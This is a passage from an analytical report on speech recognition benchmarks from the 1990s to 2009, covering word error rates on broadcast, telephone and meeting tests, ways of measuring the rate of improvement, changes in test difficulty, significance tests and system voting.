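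Error rates depended heavily on the source of the calls. While preparing for the 2002 test, Cambridge tried one set of acoustic models on samples from all three sources. The error rate was 19.3% on Switchboard-1, 35.6% on Switchboard-2 and 35.8% on mobile calls. A likely explanation is that almost all of the training recordings came from Switchboard-1. The mobile phones themselves can't be the main cause, since the other Switchboard-2 calls had nearly the same error rate. In an earlier version of the system, adding about 17 hours of mobile calls to the training data reduced the error rate on mobile calls only slightly, from 42.5% to 41.7%.

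These samples included Switchboard-1 calls from the 2000 official test and Switchboard-2 calls from the 1998 test. Drawing a line from the 1998 result to the 2000 result would therefore count a change of recordings as progress. The drop from 25.4% in 2000 to 23.9% in 2002 has a similar problem, because it is a relative reduction of about 6%, much smaller than the differences between sources.

Telephone tests continued under EARS in spring 2003 and October 2004, the last ones on NIST's list of Rich Transcription tests. The test material changed often, and the chart has separate labels for Switchboard, Switchboard II, Switchboard Cellular and a newer collection, Fisher. Anyone judging whether telephone recognition stopped improving after 2001 has to account for these changes.

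The next table gives the main broadcast and telephone results together. LIMSI's result of 1996 may not have been the lowest that year.

| Recordings | Test date | WER | System | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | 1995 | About 27% | Not named | Pilot on *Marketplace* |
| Broadcast news | Nov 1996 | 27.1% | LIMSI | Programmes already divided into segments |
| Broadcast news | 1997 | 16.2% | Not named | Programmes not divided |
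| Broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% | IBM | Unlimited processing time |
| Broadcast news | 1998 | 16.1% | Not named | Less than ten times the recording's length |
| Telephone calls | Around 1993 | About 78% | Not named | Switchboard-1, little training data |
| Telephone calls | Mar 2000 | 25.4% | Cambridge HTK | Switchboard-1 and CallHome |
| Telephone calls | Mar 2000 | 25.1% | NIST's vote | Same calls, several systems combined |
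| Telephone calls | Apr 2002 | 23.9% | Cambridge HTK | Switchboard-1, Switchboard-2 and mobile calls |

### Meetings

NIST sponsored the meeting tests itself, and several research programmes shared the work. Among them were CHIL and AMIDA, which had European Union funding, and VACE, an American programme that dealt mainly with video. *The NIST Meeting Room Pilot Corpus* (2004) describes meetings as an attractive next challenge because people talk about anything, they interrupt each other, and the microphones are out of the way.

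The first test, in 2002, had only eight ten-minute excerpts and two entrants, SRI and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Garofolo, Laprun and Fiscus report in *The Rich Transcription 2004 Spring Meeting Recognition Evaluation* that with a microphone on each person, error rates were similar to those on telephone conversations. With a single distant microphone, error rates were nearly twice as high, even though NIST left out every passage in which people talked at once.

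One meeting in the 2004 test shows why distance from the microphone matters so much. The recognisers did especially badly on it, and when Garofolo and colleagues watched the video, they saw a participant speaking from a whiteboard at the side of the room, several feet from the nearest microphone. Two colleagues at the table had turned to face him, and so away from the microphones. A fourth person faced a screen and typed while she talked. Sound reflecting off the walls adds to the problem, because a distant microphone picks up each word several times, first directly and then as echoes.

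Error rates were lower with several distant microphones than with one. In 2004 the lowest were 44.9% with several and 49.8% with one, both achieved by a joint team from CMU and the University of Karlsruhe. *From Switchboard to Meetings* describes how another team, from SRI, the University of Washington and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, adapted a telephone recogniser to meetings. The team reduced noise and combined the microphone signals after aligning them in time, since a voice reaches some microphones slightly later than others. With several distant microphones, the adapted system had an error rate 22% lower than the original telephone system and 29% lower than the team's 2002 meeting system. With head-worn microphones, the reductions were smaller, at 9% and 16%.

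Head-worn microphones also picked up the voices of people nearby, so a recogniser that transcribed everything it received would attribute those people's words to the wearer. Panasonic and Virage, two companies in the 2004 test, had taken no precautions against this. Their systems inserted so many extra words that they scored worse with head-worn microphones than with distant ones.

### Scoring people who talk at once

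In the 2004 recordings, 78% of the words came in passages where speakers' turns overlapped. NIST's usual scoring program, sclite, compares one output with one reference transcript, so it could not score these passages. The official error rate of 44.9% is therefore based on only 4,496 of the 20,697 words, probably the easier ones.

NIST built a new program to score the rest. It first divides the recording into passages wherever nobody is talking, and assigns each output word to a passage by its time. Within each passage, it keeps a separate reference transcript for each talker and aligns the recogniser's single stream of words with all of them at once. An output word can match a word from any talker if the times fit, and the program again picks the most favourable alignment.

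Suppose Anna says "we should wait until Monday" and Ben says "no" halfway through. If the output is "we should no wait until Monday", the scoring program can match "no" to Ben and the rest to Anna, and count no errors. A reader of that transcript would have little idea who said what. Garofolo and colleagues call the method "maximally forgiving", so scores on overlapping speech are, if anything, too favourable.

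The calculation grows quickly because each talker adds a dimension to the table of possible alignments. If the output and each talker have fifty words, the table has 50², or 2,500, entries for one talker and 50⁵, or more than 300 million, for four, before any shortcuts. In 2004 NIST could score passages with up to three talkers, which raised the share of usable words from 22% to 71%, and the CMU and Karlsruhe team's error rate rose to 56%. By 2007 the limit was four talkers, and the scores covered 99.3% of the conference material.

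Another test in 2007 required systems to assign each word to the right speaker. SRI and ICSI had the lowest error rate on conference meetings, 40.3%, in passages with up to three speakers. Words assigned to the wrong speaker accounted for 2.8 percentage points of this, compared with 10.7 points of the AMIDA team's 54.2%. The 40.3% should not be compared directly with the ordinary transcription score of 40.6%, which has a higher limit on the number of speakers and so covers more of the recordings.

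### Meeting results from 2004 to 2007

From 2005 the tests also included lectures to small groups, which CHIL's partners recorded. Error rates were higher for lectures than for conference meetings, even though one person does most of the talking in a lecture. The table gives the lowest rates that Fiscus and colleagues list. The "distant" rates are for several distant microphones, with up to four talkers scored, and the "head-worn" rates cover all speech.

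| Test | Conference, distant | Conference, head-worn | Lecture, distant | Lecture, head-worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 53.6% | 32.7% | – | – |
| 2005 | 38.1% | 25.9% | 46.1% | 28.1% |
| 2006 | 46.3% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| 2007 | 40.6% | 25.7% | 49.8% | 30.7% |

In the 2004 line, the head-worn figure comes from a version of the SRI, ICSI and Washington system that the team submitted after fixing a fault; the original scored 34.8%. The distant figure, 53.6% with up to four talkers, is lower than the 56% that NIST first reported with up to three. Allowing more talkers should make the task harder, so NIST had probably rescored the results or used a corrected system.

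Error rates show no steady trend after 2005. For conference meetings, the lowest error rate with distant microphones rose by about eight percentage points in 2006, then fell by almost six in 2007, while the rate with head-worn microphones rose by a relative 6% from 2006 to 2007. Each test used a new set of only about eight conference meetings, so a few people sitting in awkward places could account for swings of this size. The 2007 lectures also had fewer participants and more discussion than those of 2006.

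Of the meeting results, those from head-worn microphones are the most comparable to telephone results, because both use a microphone near each speaker's mouth. In 2007 Fiscus and colleagues reported that meeting error rates were 25% higher than those in earlier telephone tests. If they meant the head-worn conference rate of 25.7%, the telephone rate would have been about 20.6%, lower than the best result of 2002. They don't say which telephone test they used, so this is only a rough indication that telephone recognition had improved under EARS.

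The organisers planned another round for autumn 2008, with more excerpts and a wider range of group sizes, but NIST's list has no test that year. The series ends with the 2009 meeting test, which included some meetings held over a video link. AMIDA's recogniser had an error rate a relative 6% to 13% lower than in 2007 and ran about five times as fast.

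## Calculating the rate of improvement

Two error rates and the time between them are enough to calculate a rate of improvement. Suppose the error rate falls by the same share r every year. After t years, a starting rate E₁ has become

E₂ = E₁ × (1 − r)^t

and solving this for r gives the yearly relative reduction:

r = 1 − (E₂/E₁)^(1/t)

The halving time h is the number of years after which (1 − r)^h equals one half, so

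h = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

On broadcast news, the lowest error rate fell from about 27% in the 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998, so the halving time is three years. E₂/E₁ is 0.5 and its cube root is 0.794, so r is about 21% a year. Dividing the total reduction of 50% by three gives 16.7% a year, which is too low because each year's reduction applies only to the errors that earlier years left. Three years at 16.7% would bring 27% down only to 15.6%.

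The annual rate of improvement depends on the time span as well as the size of the fall in error rate. A fivefold fall works out at 15% a year over ten years and 27.5% a year over five. In *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, Makhoul and Schwartz (1994) mention both spans, ten years for the whole field and five for the ARPA programme.

### The rates for seven benchmarks

The table gives the rate of improvement for every benchmark with at least three roughly comparable results, meaning results on the same kind of speech under similar rules. The comparison is loose because the recordings were new each time and the 1995 broadcasts came from a single programme. The newspaper row ends with the 7.2% error rate that Zue, Cole and Ward give in *Speech Recognition* for the best system of 1994 on read business news.

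| Benchmark | Span | Points | First and last WER | Yearly reduction, end points only | Yearly reduction, fitted line | Halving time, end points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS queries | Feb 1991 to Dec 1993 | 3 | 15.7%, 3.3% | 42% | 43% | 1.3 years |
| Newspaper text, 20,000 words or more | Nov 1992 to Nov 1994 | 3 | 12.8%, 7.2% | 25% | 25% | 2.4 years |
| Broadcast news | 1995 to 1998 | 4 | 27%, 13.5% | 21% | 23% | 3.0 years |
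| Conference meetings, distant microphones | 2004 to 2007 | 4 | 53.6%, 40.6% | 9% | 6% | 7.5 years |
| Conference meetings, head-worn microphones | 2004 to 2007 | 4 | 32.7%, 25.7% | 8% | 8% | 8.6 years |
| Lectures, distant microphones | 2005 to 2007 | 3 | 46.1%, 49.8% | 4% rise | 4% rise | None |
| Lectures, head-worn microphones | 2005 to 2007 | 3 | 28.1%, 30.7% | 5% rise | 5% rise | None |

Several well-known benchmarks are missing from this calculation. Resource Management has only one firm result, from 1991. The 5,000-word newspaper test has two, not counting the hurried rehearsal of February 1992. For telephone calls, the recordings and training data changed too much between results to compare them.

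The rates of improvement fall almost steadily down the table, which is roughly in date order. Progress may have slowed, but the tasks also became harder in almost the same order, from flight queries to people talking across a table, and seven short series aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Progress may also be unusually fast early in a benchmark's life. On ATIS, the error rate fell by 52% a year between February 1991 and November 1992, and by 22% a year over the following thirteen months. Laboratories were still collecting suitable training recordings in the first period, so a rate calculated from a benchmark's first test partly measures how quickly people got used to the task.

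### Moving the end points

With so few results, the choice of first and last year can change the answer a great deal. LIMSI's broadcast result for 1996 was 27.1%, almost the same as the pilot's. Starting from 1996 instead of 1995 therefore gives nearly the same fall over two years instead of three, which raises the yearly reduction from 21% to 29% and shortens the halving time from three years to two. Using Cambridge's 13.8% for 1998 instead of IBM's narrowly winning 13.5% only lowers the yearly reduction since 1995 from 21% to 20%.

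For conference meetings with distant microphones, moving the start by one year reverses the trend: the error rate fell by 9% a year from 2004 to 2007 but rose by 3% a year from 2005 to 2007. The starting point also affects the newspaper rate. The yearly reduction is 45% instead of 25% if the series begins with the February 1992 rehearsal, when the error rate was 37.9%.

Careless dating can also distort the yearly rate. The ATIS results span 34 months, from February 1991 to December 1993. Treating that as two years, by subtracting 1991 from 1993, raises the calculated yearly reduction in error rate from 42% to 54%. Some sources don't give an exact date. *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*, from Cambridge University's engineering department (CUED), gives error rates of around 15% for the best recognisers of "the early 1990s" on a 20,000-word task and 7% for Cambridge's 1994 system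 on a harder one. The yearly reduction is 32% if the 15% figure dates from 1992, but 17% if it dates from 1990.

Reading values off a chart adds another error. The NIST slide *Speech to Text* prints no values beside its points. Misplacing a point by a twentieth of the distance between the 10% and 100% marks makes the error rate about 12% too high or too low. Reading the last broadcast result that much too high would lower the calculated yearly reduction from 21% to 17.5%.

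A fitted line uses all the results instead of two. The usual method is to take the logarithm of each error rate and find the straight line

ln E = a − bt

that has the smallest sum of squared distances from the points. The yearly reduction is then 1 − e^(−b). For broadcast news b is 0.259, which gives 23% a year and a halving time of 2.7 years. The fitted rate is a little higher than the two-point rate because most of the fall came between 1996 and 1997, in the middle of the series.

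Fitting protects against one odd result in a long series, but it can't do much for a series this short. For four results at equal intervals, with logarithms y₁ to y₄, the slope of the line works out as

[3(y₄ − y₁) + (y₃ − y₂)] / 10

so a change in either end point moves the slope three times as much as the same change in a middle one. With three equally spaced results the middle one drops out altogether, and the line has exactly the slope of the two-point calculation. This is why the two rates are identical for lectures.

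Neither method shows how uneven the progress was. The broadcast news error rate stayed level in the first year, fell by 40% in the second and fell by 17% in the third, so no single year matched the average annual reduction of 21%.

### Which scale to use

All these rates treat a fall in WER from 40% to 20% as equal to a fall from 4% to 2%. This is a choice of scale, and other scales give different answers. The next table shows four of the record's falls in error, measured in three ways. Percentage accuracy is 100% minus the WER. The log-odds of the error is log(WER/(1 − WER)), with the WER written as a fraction. For example, a WER of 20% means odds of one to four.

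| Fall in WER | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | Fall in ln WER | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, around 1993 to 2000: 78% to 25.4% | 52.6 | 1.12 | 2.34 |
| Conference meetings, distant microphones, 2004 to 2007: 53.6% to 40.6% | 13.0 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Broadcast news, 1995 to 1998: 27% to 13.5% | 13.5 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| ATIS, 1991 to 1993: 15.7% to 3.3% | 12.4 | 1.56 | 1.70 |

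Accuracy rose by about the same amount on meetings, broadcasts and flight queries (ATIS). On the logarithmic scale, where halving the error rate counts as 0.69, ATIS improved more than five times as much as meetings. Telephone calls improved more than ATIS in accuracy and in log-odds, but less on the logarithmic scale.

Percentage accuracy makes steady progress look like a slowdown. If the error rate falls by a share r each year, the year's gain in accuracy is r times the error rate at the start of that year, so the gains shrink as the errors do. Suppose broadcast recognition had kept halving its errors every three years after 1998. Accuracy would have risen by 13.5 points in the first three years, 6.75 in the next three and about 3.4 in the three after that, even though the yearly relative reduction in errors stayed the same.

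Sarah Constantin made this mistake when she wrote on her blog, srconstantin, that progress in image recognition was slowing down. She later added a note at the top of the post saying she had been wrong. In a follow-up post, Constantin (2017) argues that the negative logarithm of the error rate is a more meaningful measure for any task where a perfect score is 100%. Accuracy has to flatten out as it approaches that limit, however fast errors fall, but an exponential fall in errors appears as a straight line on her scale. When she replotted the image recognition results this way, some of the lines were clearly straight.

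She also concludes that if computing power keeps growing exponentially, a straight line means each doubling brings roughly the same return. This conclusion is less well supported, because training data and methods were changing over the same years.

Real slowdowns are still visible on a logarithmic scale. The ATIS error rate fell by 52% a year and then by 22% a year, which is a slowdown on any of the three scales. Handwritten digit recognition, one of Constantin's own examples, also slowed on all three. Its lowest error rate roughly halved in five years and then took about fifteen more to halve again.

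Counting absolute errors is also reasonable, because users have to correct each one. A 1,000-word broadcast transcript has 270 errors at a WER of 27% and 135 at 13.5%. If each correction takes five seconds, the halving saves more than eleven minutes. Halving again from 4% to 2% saves 20 corrections, or less than two minutes. Someone paying for corrected transcripts would be right to value the first improvement much more, even though both halvings cover the same distance on a logarithmic scale.

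The argument is weaker at high error rates. Going from 78% to 50% removes 280 errors from the same transcript, but typing it from scratch is still quicker than correcting the remaining 500. The argument can also fail at very low rates, where a user may care about how long the recogniser runs without a mistake. Halving the rate from 2% to 1% saves few corrections, but it doubles the average distance between errors from 50 words to 100.

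The log-odds scale is less common. The best reason for using it comes from a small experiment by the speech researchers Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen, described in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*. They changed only the language model, keeping the same acoustic models and the same test recordings of newspaper text read aloud, with a 5,000-word vocabulary. With a trigram model, the perplexity was 58 and the WER was 5.1%. These rose to 110 and 7.4% with a bigram model, 742 and 32.8% with a model that used only single-word frequencies, and 4,987 and 69.2% with no language model.

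The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the entropy of the language model, which measures uncertainty about the next word in bits. Going from the trigram model to the bigram model, each extra bit added about 2.5 percentage points to the WER. Between the last two conditions, each bit added about 13 points. In log-odds, the increases per bit were much more even, at 0.44, 0.66 and 0.56. If this holds generally, log-odds is the right scale for judging whether the same change in difficulty affects a poor recogniser as much as a good one. But the pattern rests on only four points from one recogniser, and Language Log presents it as a chance observation that nobody seems to have discussed before.

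Log-odds also can't be calculated for a WER above 100%, such as the worst of 1987, because 1 − WER is negative and the logarithm is undefined. When errors are rare, log-odds offers little advantage because it almost matches the plain logarithm. A fall from 4% to 2% is 0.71 in log-odds and 0.69 in the plain logarithm.

The plain logarithm is the most suitable of the three scales for comparing the speed of progress on different tests. It underlies the yearly relative reduction, works for error rates above 100%, and doesn't itself make progress appear to slow. Absolute errors are usually better for judging whether the improvement was worth having.

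### What a best-result curve leaves out

Whatever the scale, the curves plot only the best results. If everyone keeps using the same test set and the curve shows the lowest error rate so far, it can only fall or stay level. If a laboratory spends a year on an idea and ends up with a worse system, the curve doesn't show it. NIST's curves also show only the best result in each test. They could rise, as the meeting results did in 2006, but only because the recordings and entrants changed between tests.

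The winning score also depends on how many systems take part. If the systems are equally good, their error rates might differ only by luck, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The lowest of six error rates would then be 1.27σ below the mean on average, and the lowest of fifteen would be 1.74σ below. The best result therefore tends to improve when more laboratories enter, even if the systems are no better.

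Six laboratories took part in the newspaper test of November 1992, and according to CUED, Cambridge's system beat fourteen others in 1994. The best score tends to improve by luck as more systems enter, but even if luck alone spread the scores by a full percentage point, the extra entrants would explain only about half a point of the fall from 12.8% to 7.2%. This effect matters much more when hundreds of teams try their systems on one test set and the leaders are a tenth of a point apart.

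Records of ordinary research give a better idea of how small most steps were. ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, lists results from 1990s workshops on telephone conversations. One project gave the language model information about disfluencies and each utterance's role in the conversation, which lowered the error rate from 54.8% to 53.7% at best. Another used linguistic structure and lowered it from 46.2% to 45.4%. Both are relative reductions of about 2%. A 20% reduction would take about eleven of these in a row, and the gains from separate ideas often don't add up when the ideas are combined.

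Official tests also had failures. In the March 2000 telephone test, NIST relabelled BBN's faulty first run "bbn1-bug" and had to recalculate its vote across the systems after BBN and AT&T submitted corrected runs. A curve of best results would leave this out, since it would show only Cambridge's 25.4% error rate for that test.

The six main entries in that test had a median error rate of about 29.5%, some way behind the best entry and hardly better than Dragon's 1998 system. A curve of medians would have made telephone recognition in 2000 look less advanced, but medians can also mislead, because a few weak newcomers can raise the median while every other system improves.

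Within the ARPA programme, the best result was probably a fair guide to what other laboratories would soon achieve. Makhoul and Schwartz write that the sites, which tested their systems on Resource Management every six to nine months, quickly adopted whatever had worked at the others. Laboratories and companies outside the programme could read the papers, but they didn't necessarily have the staff or computers to do the same.

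Even the winning system's score is an average over speakers, and Makhoul and Schwartz warn that the error rate for one person may be several times higher or lower. The tests they summarise used only native speakers of American English. When researchers tried four non-native speakers on Resource Management, the error rate was eight times as high. Eliminating that difference would take three halvings, or about nine years at the pace of the broadcast tests. Adapting the recogniser with two minutes of speech from each of the four speakers reduced their average error rate by a factor of five.

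## Checking whether successive tests were equally hard

When a benchmark uses new recordings each year, its error rate can fall because the recognisers improved or because the recordings were easier. NIST compared the difficulty of the 1997 and 1998 broadcast-news tests by running one unchanged recogniser, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx III, on both. Pallett and colleagues give its WER as 27.1% on the 1997 recordings and 25.8% on the 1998 recordings. The 1998 recordings were therefore somewhat easier, at least for Sphinx III.

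The lowest WER in the official tests fell from 16.2% to 13.5% that year, a relative reduction of 16.7%. If the easier recordings would have lowered the 1997 winner's errors in the same proportion as Sphinx III's, its error rate on the 1998 set would have been

16.2% × 25.8 / 27.1 = 15.4%

The fall from 15.4% to 13.5% is a relative reduction of 12.5%. The best result improved by 2.7 percentage points, of which about 0.8 came from easier recordings and 1.9 from better recognisers.

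A difference of this size matters little in one year, but if each new test were easier than the last by the same proportion, error rates would fall by 22% over five steps without any improvement in the recognisers.

NIST had tried to prevent this. In *Data Selection for Broadcast News CSR Evaluations* (1998), Fisher, Liggett and colleagues explain that they chose the 1997 recordings together with a statistically equivalent set for a future test. ISIP's *The Broadcast News Recognition Task* lists low variability from year to year, random excerpts and recent broadcasts among the aims. Using recent broadcasts conflicts somewhat with keeping variability low, because recent news brings new names and topics. The two sets still differed by about 5% for Sphinx III, so benchmarks with less careful selection may well have changed more in difficulty.

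### How far one recogniser can represent the others

Sphinx III made nearly twice as many errors as the 1998 winner, so the easier recordings may have affected the two systems differently. The table shows how the result changes under three simple assumptions about that effect.

| Effect of the easier recordings on every system | 1997 best result, adjusted | Relative reduction to 13.5% |
|---|---|---|
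| Errors fall by the same proportion | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Log-odds of the error fall by the same amount | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| Errors fall by the same number of percentage points | 14.9% | 9.4% |

If the best systems gained nothing from the easier recordings, the original 16.7% would stand.

There is good evidence that difficulty does not affect all systems alike. Liggett and Fisher (1998), in *Insights From the Broadcast News Benchmark Tests*, analysed the 1996 and 1997 results and found portions of the recordings that some systems could handle and others could not. If the 1998 set had fewer such portions, Sphinx III may have gained more than the best systems did, and the correction would be too large. The effect of changing microphones was even more uneven in November 1992. Moving from the headset to other microphones multiplied errors by 4.8 for one version of CMU's recogniser, but by only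 1.9 for the version that adjusted for the microphone.

The effect can be smaller when two systems have a similar design. Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, compared two recognisers from 2004 on the telephone calls of NIST's 2003 test. The recogniser from SRI and its partners made about 10% more errors than Cambridge's on ordinary words, 24% more on listeners' responses such as "uh-huh", and 7% fewer on words the transcribers had been unsure of. The last two groups were only about 1% of the words, so changing their share of the test would barely have altered the comparison.

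Laboratories could avoid the problem by running their own old and new systems on the same recordings. Cambridge's changes for 1998 lowered its error rate on the 1997 recordings by 13%. This is close to the adjusted 12.5%, which makes that figure more believable.

A similar comparison casts doubt on the previous year's much larger fall. *Development of SRI's 1997 Broadcast News Transcription System* reports error rates on the same 1996 recordings of 32.1% for SRI's 1996 system and 26.1% for its 1997 system, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The official results fell by about 40%, from LIMSI's 27.1% to 16.2%. If the best systems had improved only as much as SRI's, the 1997 rate would have been about 22%. SRI may have progressed more slowly than its competitors, and LIMSI's result may not have been the lowest of 1996. But SRI had also used these recordings to develop its 1997 system, which would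 tend to exaggerate the improvement.

Combining SRI's 18.7% with the adjusted 12.5% for 1998 gives an improvement of about 16% a year and a halving time of about four years. The official results from 1996 to 1998 give an improvement of 29% a year and a halving time of two years. Neither pair of figures is exact, but easier recordings could plausibly account for a large part of the apparent speed of progress.

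Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues (2005) report in *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* that BBN's 2004 system made around 22% fewer errors than its 2003 system on each development set. Because both systems were tested on the same recordings, this is more direct evidence of a year's progress than two official scores on different recordings, though it covers only one laboratory.

### Differences between the leading systems

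In 1998 NIST's significance tests found no significant differences among the three best broadcast systems, from IBM, LIMSI and Cambridge. Such tests estimate how likely a difference as large as the one observed would be to arise by chance if the systems were equally good.

For connected speech, the main difficulty is that errors cluster. If a recogniser misses one word, its language model may make an error on the next word more likely. *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms* (Gillick and Cox, 1989) recommends a matched-pairs test because it does not require errors to be independent.

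NIST's version divides the test into short segments, separated by words that both systems recognised correctly. Errors within a segment may be related, but errors in different segments should be nearly independent. The test subtracts one system's error count from the other's in each segment and calculates

z = d / (s / √n)

where d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of segments. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

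Suppose one system averages 0.05 fewer errors per segment than another, and the per-segment differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. With 1,000 segments, z is 1.3 and the difference could easily be luck. If the average difference is the same over 4,000 segments, z is 2.6, which is significant. Pairing the results by segment makes the test more sensitive because a passage that is hard for both systems raises both error counts, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared difficulty.

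In a 1997 telephone speech test, for example, BBN's recogniser had a WER of 44.9% and a CMU one 45.1% (*A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, Fiscus, 1997). Of 5,919 segments with an error, 738 had errors only from BBN's system and 755 only from CMU's. A simplified test divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their sum. The result is 17/√1,493, or 0.44, which is far from significant. The full matched-pairs test also showed no significant difference.

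Significance tests can give different results because they measure different things. By 1992 NIST also used McNemar's test, which counts whole sentences with and without errors, and two tests that compare error rates speaker by speaker. In the 20,000-word newspaper test that November, Pallett and colleagues found a significant difference between CMU and BBN on the matched-pairs test but not on the other three. The speaker-by-speaker tests have far fewer data points when only a handful of people read the sentences, even if they read hundreds.

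A calculation shouldn't depend much on IBM's narrow lead over Cambridge in 1998, because the difference wasn't statistically significant, though the two systems may not have been equally good. Using Cambridge's 13.8% instead of IBM's 13.5% changes the adjusted yearly reduction from 12.5% to 10.5%.

A matched-pairs test also cannot compare the winners of 1997 and 1998 from their official scores, because the two winners transcribed different recordings. An alternative is to give each score a margin of uncertainty, which was already NIST's policy for measurements in general. Pallett and colleagues concede in their report on the 1992 tests that their speech results did not follow this policy. The scoring software pooled all the errors into one rate, without estimating how much the rate varied between speakers.

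Variation between speakers is probably the most important part of the uncertainty. Goldwater and colleagues found that error rates differed enormously between speakers, even after accounting for their choice of words, fluency, pitch, loudness and speed. Two test sets can therefore match on everything the organisers can easily measure and still differ in difficulty because they have different speakers.

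### Speed limits and voting

In the 1998 tests, error rates also depended on how much processing time the rules allowed. The best system took about 2,000 times the length of the recordings, so the three hours of test material needed about 6,000 hours, or 250 days, on one processor. Systems limited to ten times the length had to finish in 30 hours, and this limit raised the lowest WER by a relative 19%, to 16.1%.

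Comparing 16.1% with the 16.2% of the 1997 main test would suggest that recognition had hardly improved in a year. The 2002 tests avoided this misleading comparison by using separate speed classes, which LDC's *2002 Rich Transcription Broadcast News and Conversational Telephone Speech* lists for both news and telephone calls. Even a fixed time limit does not hold computing constant, since a faster processor does more computation in the same time.

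In 1998, NIST obtained a much lower error rate than any entrant without building a new recogniser, by taking a vote over all the submitted outputs. Pallett and colleagues report a WER of 10.6% for the vote, a relative reduction of 21.5% from IBM's 13.5%. That is a larger reduction than the individual systems achieved in a year.

The voting program is called ROVER, for Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction. It first lines up the outputs so that words competing for the same place in the sentence stand in one column, with a blank where a system has no word. Then it chooses the best-supported entry in each column. In this invented example, every system makes one error and the vote makes none:

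| Output | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | they | told | the | house | in | May |
| System B | they | sold | a | house | in | May |
| System C | they | sold | the | house | – | May |
| Vote | they | sold | the | house | in | May |

Aligning many outputs at once would take too much computation, so the program aligns two, adds a third to the result, and continues until it has included them all. The order in which it adds them can affect the columns, and Fiscus did not try to find the best order.

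Counting votes also produces many ties. In trials with three telephone recognisers, the program had to break 5,320 of them arbitrarily in roughly 30,000 words. Fiscus therefore tried adding each recogniser's confidence in its words, on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = α × (share of systems choosing the word) + (1 − α) × (confidence)

The confidence could be the average or the highest value among the systems that chose the word. He set α and a confidence value for blanks by trying many combinations on a fifth of the material and keeping the one with the fewest errors.

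On the 1997 telephone test, five recognisers had error rates from 44.9% to 50.2%. Combining their outputs by simple counting lowered the WER to 39.7%. Adding the highest confidence lowered it only to 39.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Voting works when the systems make different mistakes. If three systems each had a 20% chance of getting a word wrong, independently of each other, at least two of them would be wrong only 10.4% of the time. Real systems share many errors. In the comparison between BBN and CMU, both were wrong in 4,426 of the 5,919 segments with errors, about three quarters. Only one system was wrong in the remaining quarter, which still left many errors that a vote could correct.

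The gain in 1998 was much larger than in the telephone test of March 2000, probably because the leading broadcast systems were almost level.

A curve that went from the 1997 winner's 16.2% to the combined 10.6% would show a relative reduction of 35% in one year, but part of that reduction would come from voting rather than better recognisers. Leaving out the official combined results only partly solves this, because laboratories began to combine systems themselves. The Cambridge and SRI telephone recognisers of 2004 each counted as a single system, although, according to Goldwater and colleagues, each merged the results of three acoustic models.

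### Comparing different benchmarks

Comparing error rates from different benchmarks is harder still, even for the same kind of speech. NIST also tested systems for searching news recordings, and its *ASR Metrics* warns that the recognition error rates from those tests are not directly comparable with those from the broadcast-news tests. The recordings, the quality of the transcripts and the treatment of alternative word forms all differed. The human-made captions in the search collection had a WER of 10.3%.

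Benchmarks with different kinds of speech also differ in vocabulary, perplexity, speaking style and channel (the microphone, room and telephone line). Some effects of speaking style are limited to particular words. Goldwater and colleagues found that speech recognizers transcribing telephone calls made more errors on the first word of a speaker's turn, on words just before a broken-off word, and on the first of two repeated words.

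They also found high error rates for pairs of words that sounded alike and were about equally likely in context. Two tasks with the same perplexity can therefore differ in difficulty, because perplexity depends on how likely the words are, not on whether they sound alike.

Lee and Chen's experiment with four language models isolates the effect of perplexity. On Language Log, Mark Liberman plotted the log-odds of their WER against the entropy of the language model and got nearly a straight line. A least-squares fit to the published figures gives

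ln(WER / (1 − WER)) = −6.46 + 0.595 × H

where H is the entropy in bits. One more bit of entropy means twice the perplexity, and it multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.8. A rough argument makes this plausible. If the acoustic evidence for the right word is equally strong but twice as many words compete with it, the odds of choosing wrongly should about double.

The experiment has weaknesses, several of which readers raised in the comments. Recognisers give the language model extra weight in the search, and Lee and Chen used a weight of 15 throughout because it suited their two best models. Lowering it to 14 reduced the single-word model's error rate from 32.8% to about 31%. Rogier van Dalen objected that the condition without a language model is different in kind, because its word probabilities don't come from any training text. That condition would also leave the recogniser choosing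 at random between words that sound the same, such as "do" and "due".

Another commenter suggested that the WER is proportional to the square root of the perplexity. Liberman found that a line based on the square root also fitted the four points well. The two rules give different predictions outside the range of the data. For 26,000 equally likely words, the log-odds line predicts a WER of 90.5% and the square-root line predicts 163%. Liberman considered even the log-odds extrapolation unreliable.

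The Resource Management results of February 1991 provide a further check because they cover both a word-pair grammar, with a perplexity of about 60, and a free choice among 991 words, which adds about four bits. Without the grammar, the lowest speaker-independent WER rose from 3.6% to 17.0%, or 0.42 in log-odds per bit, and the lowest speaker-dependent WER rose from 1.8% to 8.7%, or 0.41 per bit. The log-odds rose at almost the same rate from two quite different error rates, which supports their use. But both slopes are lower than Liberman's 0.595, so his line can't convert error rates from one benchmark to another.

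Perplexity misses much of what made air travel queries hard to recognize. If WER had followed the Resource Management slope, the queries' lower perplexity would have put the lowest WER in February 1991 at about 2%. It was 15.7%, probably mainly because of spontaneous speech and a shortage of training recordings, neither of which perplexity measures.

Comparing yearly relative reductions instead of the error rates themselves removes part of the problem, because a constant difference in difficulty largely cancels out. It cancels poorly when error rates are high. For example, an improvement that halves the odds of an error on every task reduces a WER of 4% by about 49%, but a WER of 50% by only 33%.

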